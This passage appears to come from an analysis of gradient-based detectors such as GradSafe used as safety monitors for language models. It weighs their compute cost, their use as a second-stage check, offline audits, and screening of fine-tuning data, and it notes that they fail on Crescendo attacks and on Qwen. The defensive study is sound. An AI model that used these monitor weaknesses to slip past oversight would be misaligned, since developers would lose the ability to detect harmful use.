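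None of these descriptions mentions gradients, but that is only weak evidence that no developer uses them. Companies have good reason to hide details of their monitors from attackers, and they might never publicly describe an internal audit. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The known computing overhead is a stronger reason to doubt that developers run gradient scores on every prompt. The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23%, which was already an obstacle, and a full gradient check would usually add more.

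### Where gradients could still be useful

A gradient check could run as a second stage, only on prompts that a monitor using less compute has already flagged. If the first monitor flags 1% of prompts, the check adds only about 0.03 forward passes per prompt on average, but it has to correct the first monitor's mistakes. If GradSafe matched the best detection rate that Sheta and colleagues measured on real conversations at a 10% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it could raise precision from 5% to about 21%. But it would discard nearly half of the attacks that the first monitor had caught. A language-model reviewer is probably a better choice because it can read the reply as well as the prompt, and its reasons are easier for a person to check.

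An offline audit can run overnight on stored conversations, so a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter. The operator can also pool prompts by account, and an attacker gets no immediate feedback from a flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related kind of offline monitoring, which covers most internal use of its AI agents and could accommodate slow checks. The main difficulty is accuracy, because GradSafe failed on Crescendo and on Qwen for reasons unrelated to speed.

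Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and screening those examples is the most natural use for a gradient score. The gradient measures how an example would change the model, which is what the developer needs to know. Each example also includes the reply that the customer wants the model to learn, so the missing-target problem disappears. Training computes gradients anyway, so much of the extra computation comes from separating them by example and comparing them with a reference. This use needs its own tests, because a detector's results on prompts don't show whether it can find examples that would weaken a model's safety training.
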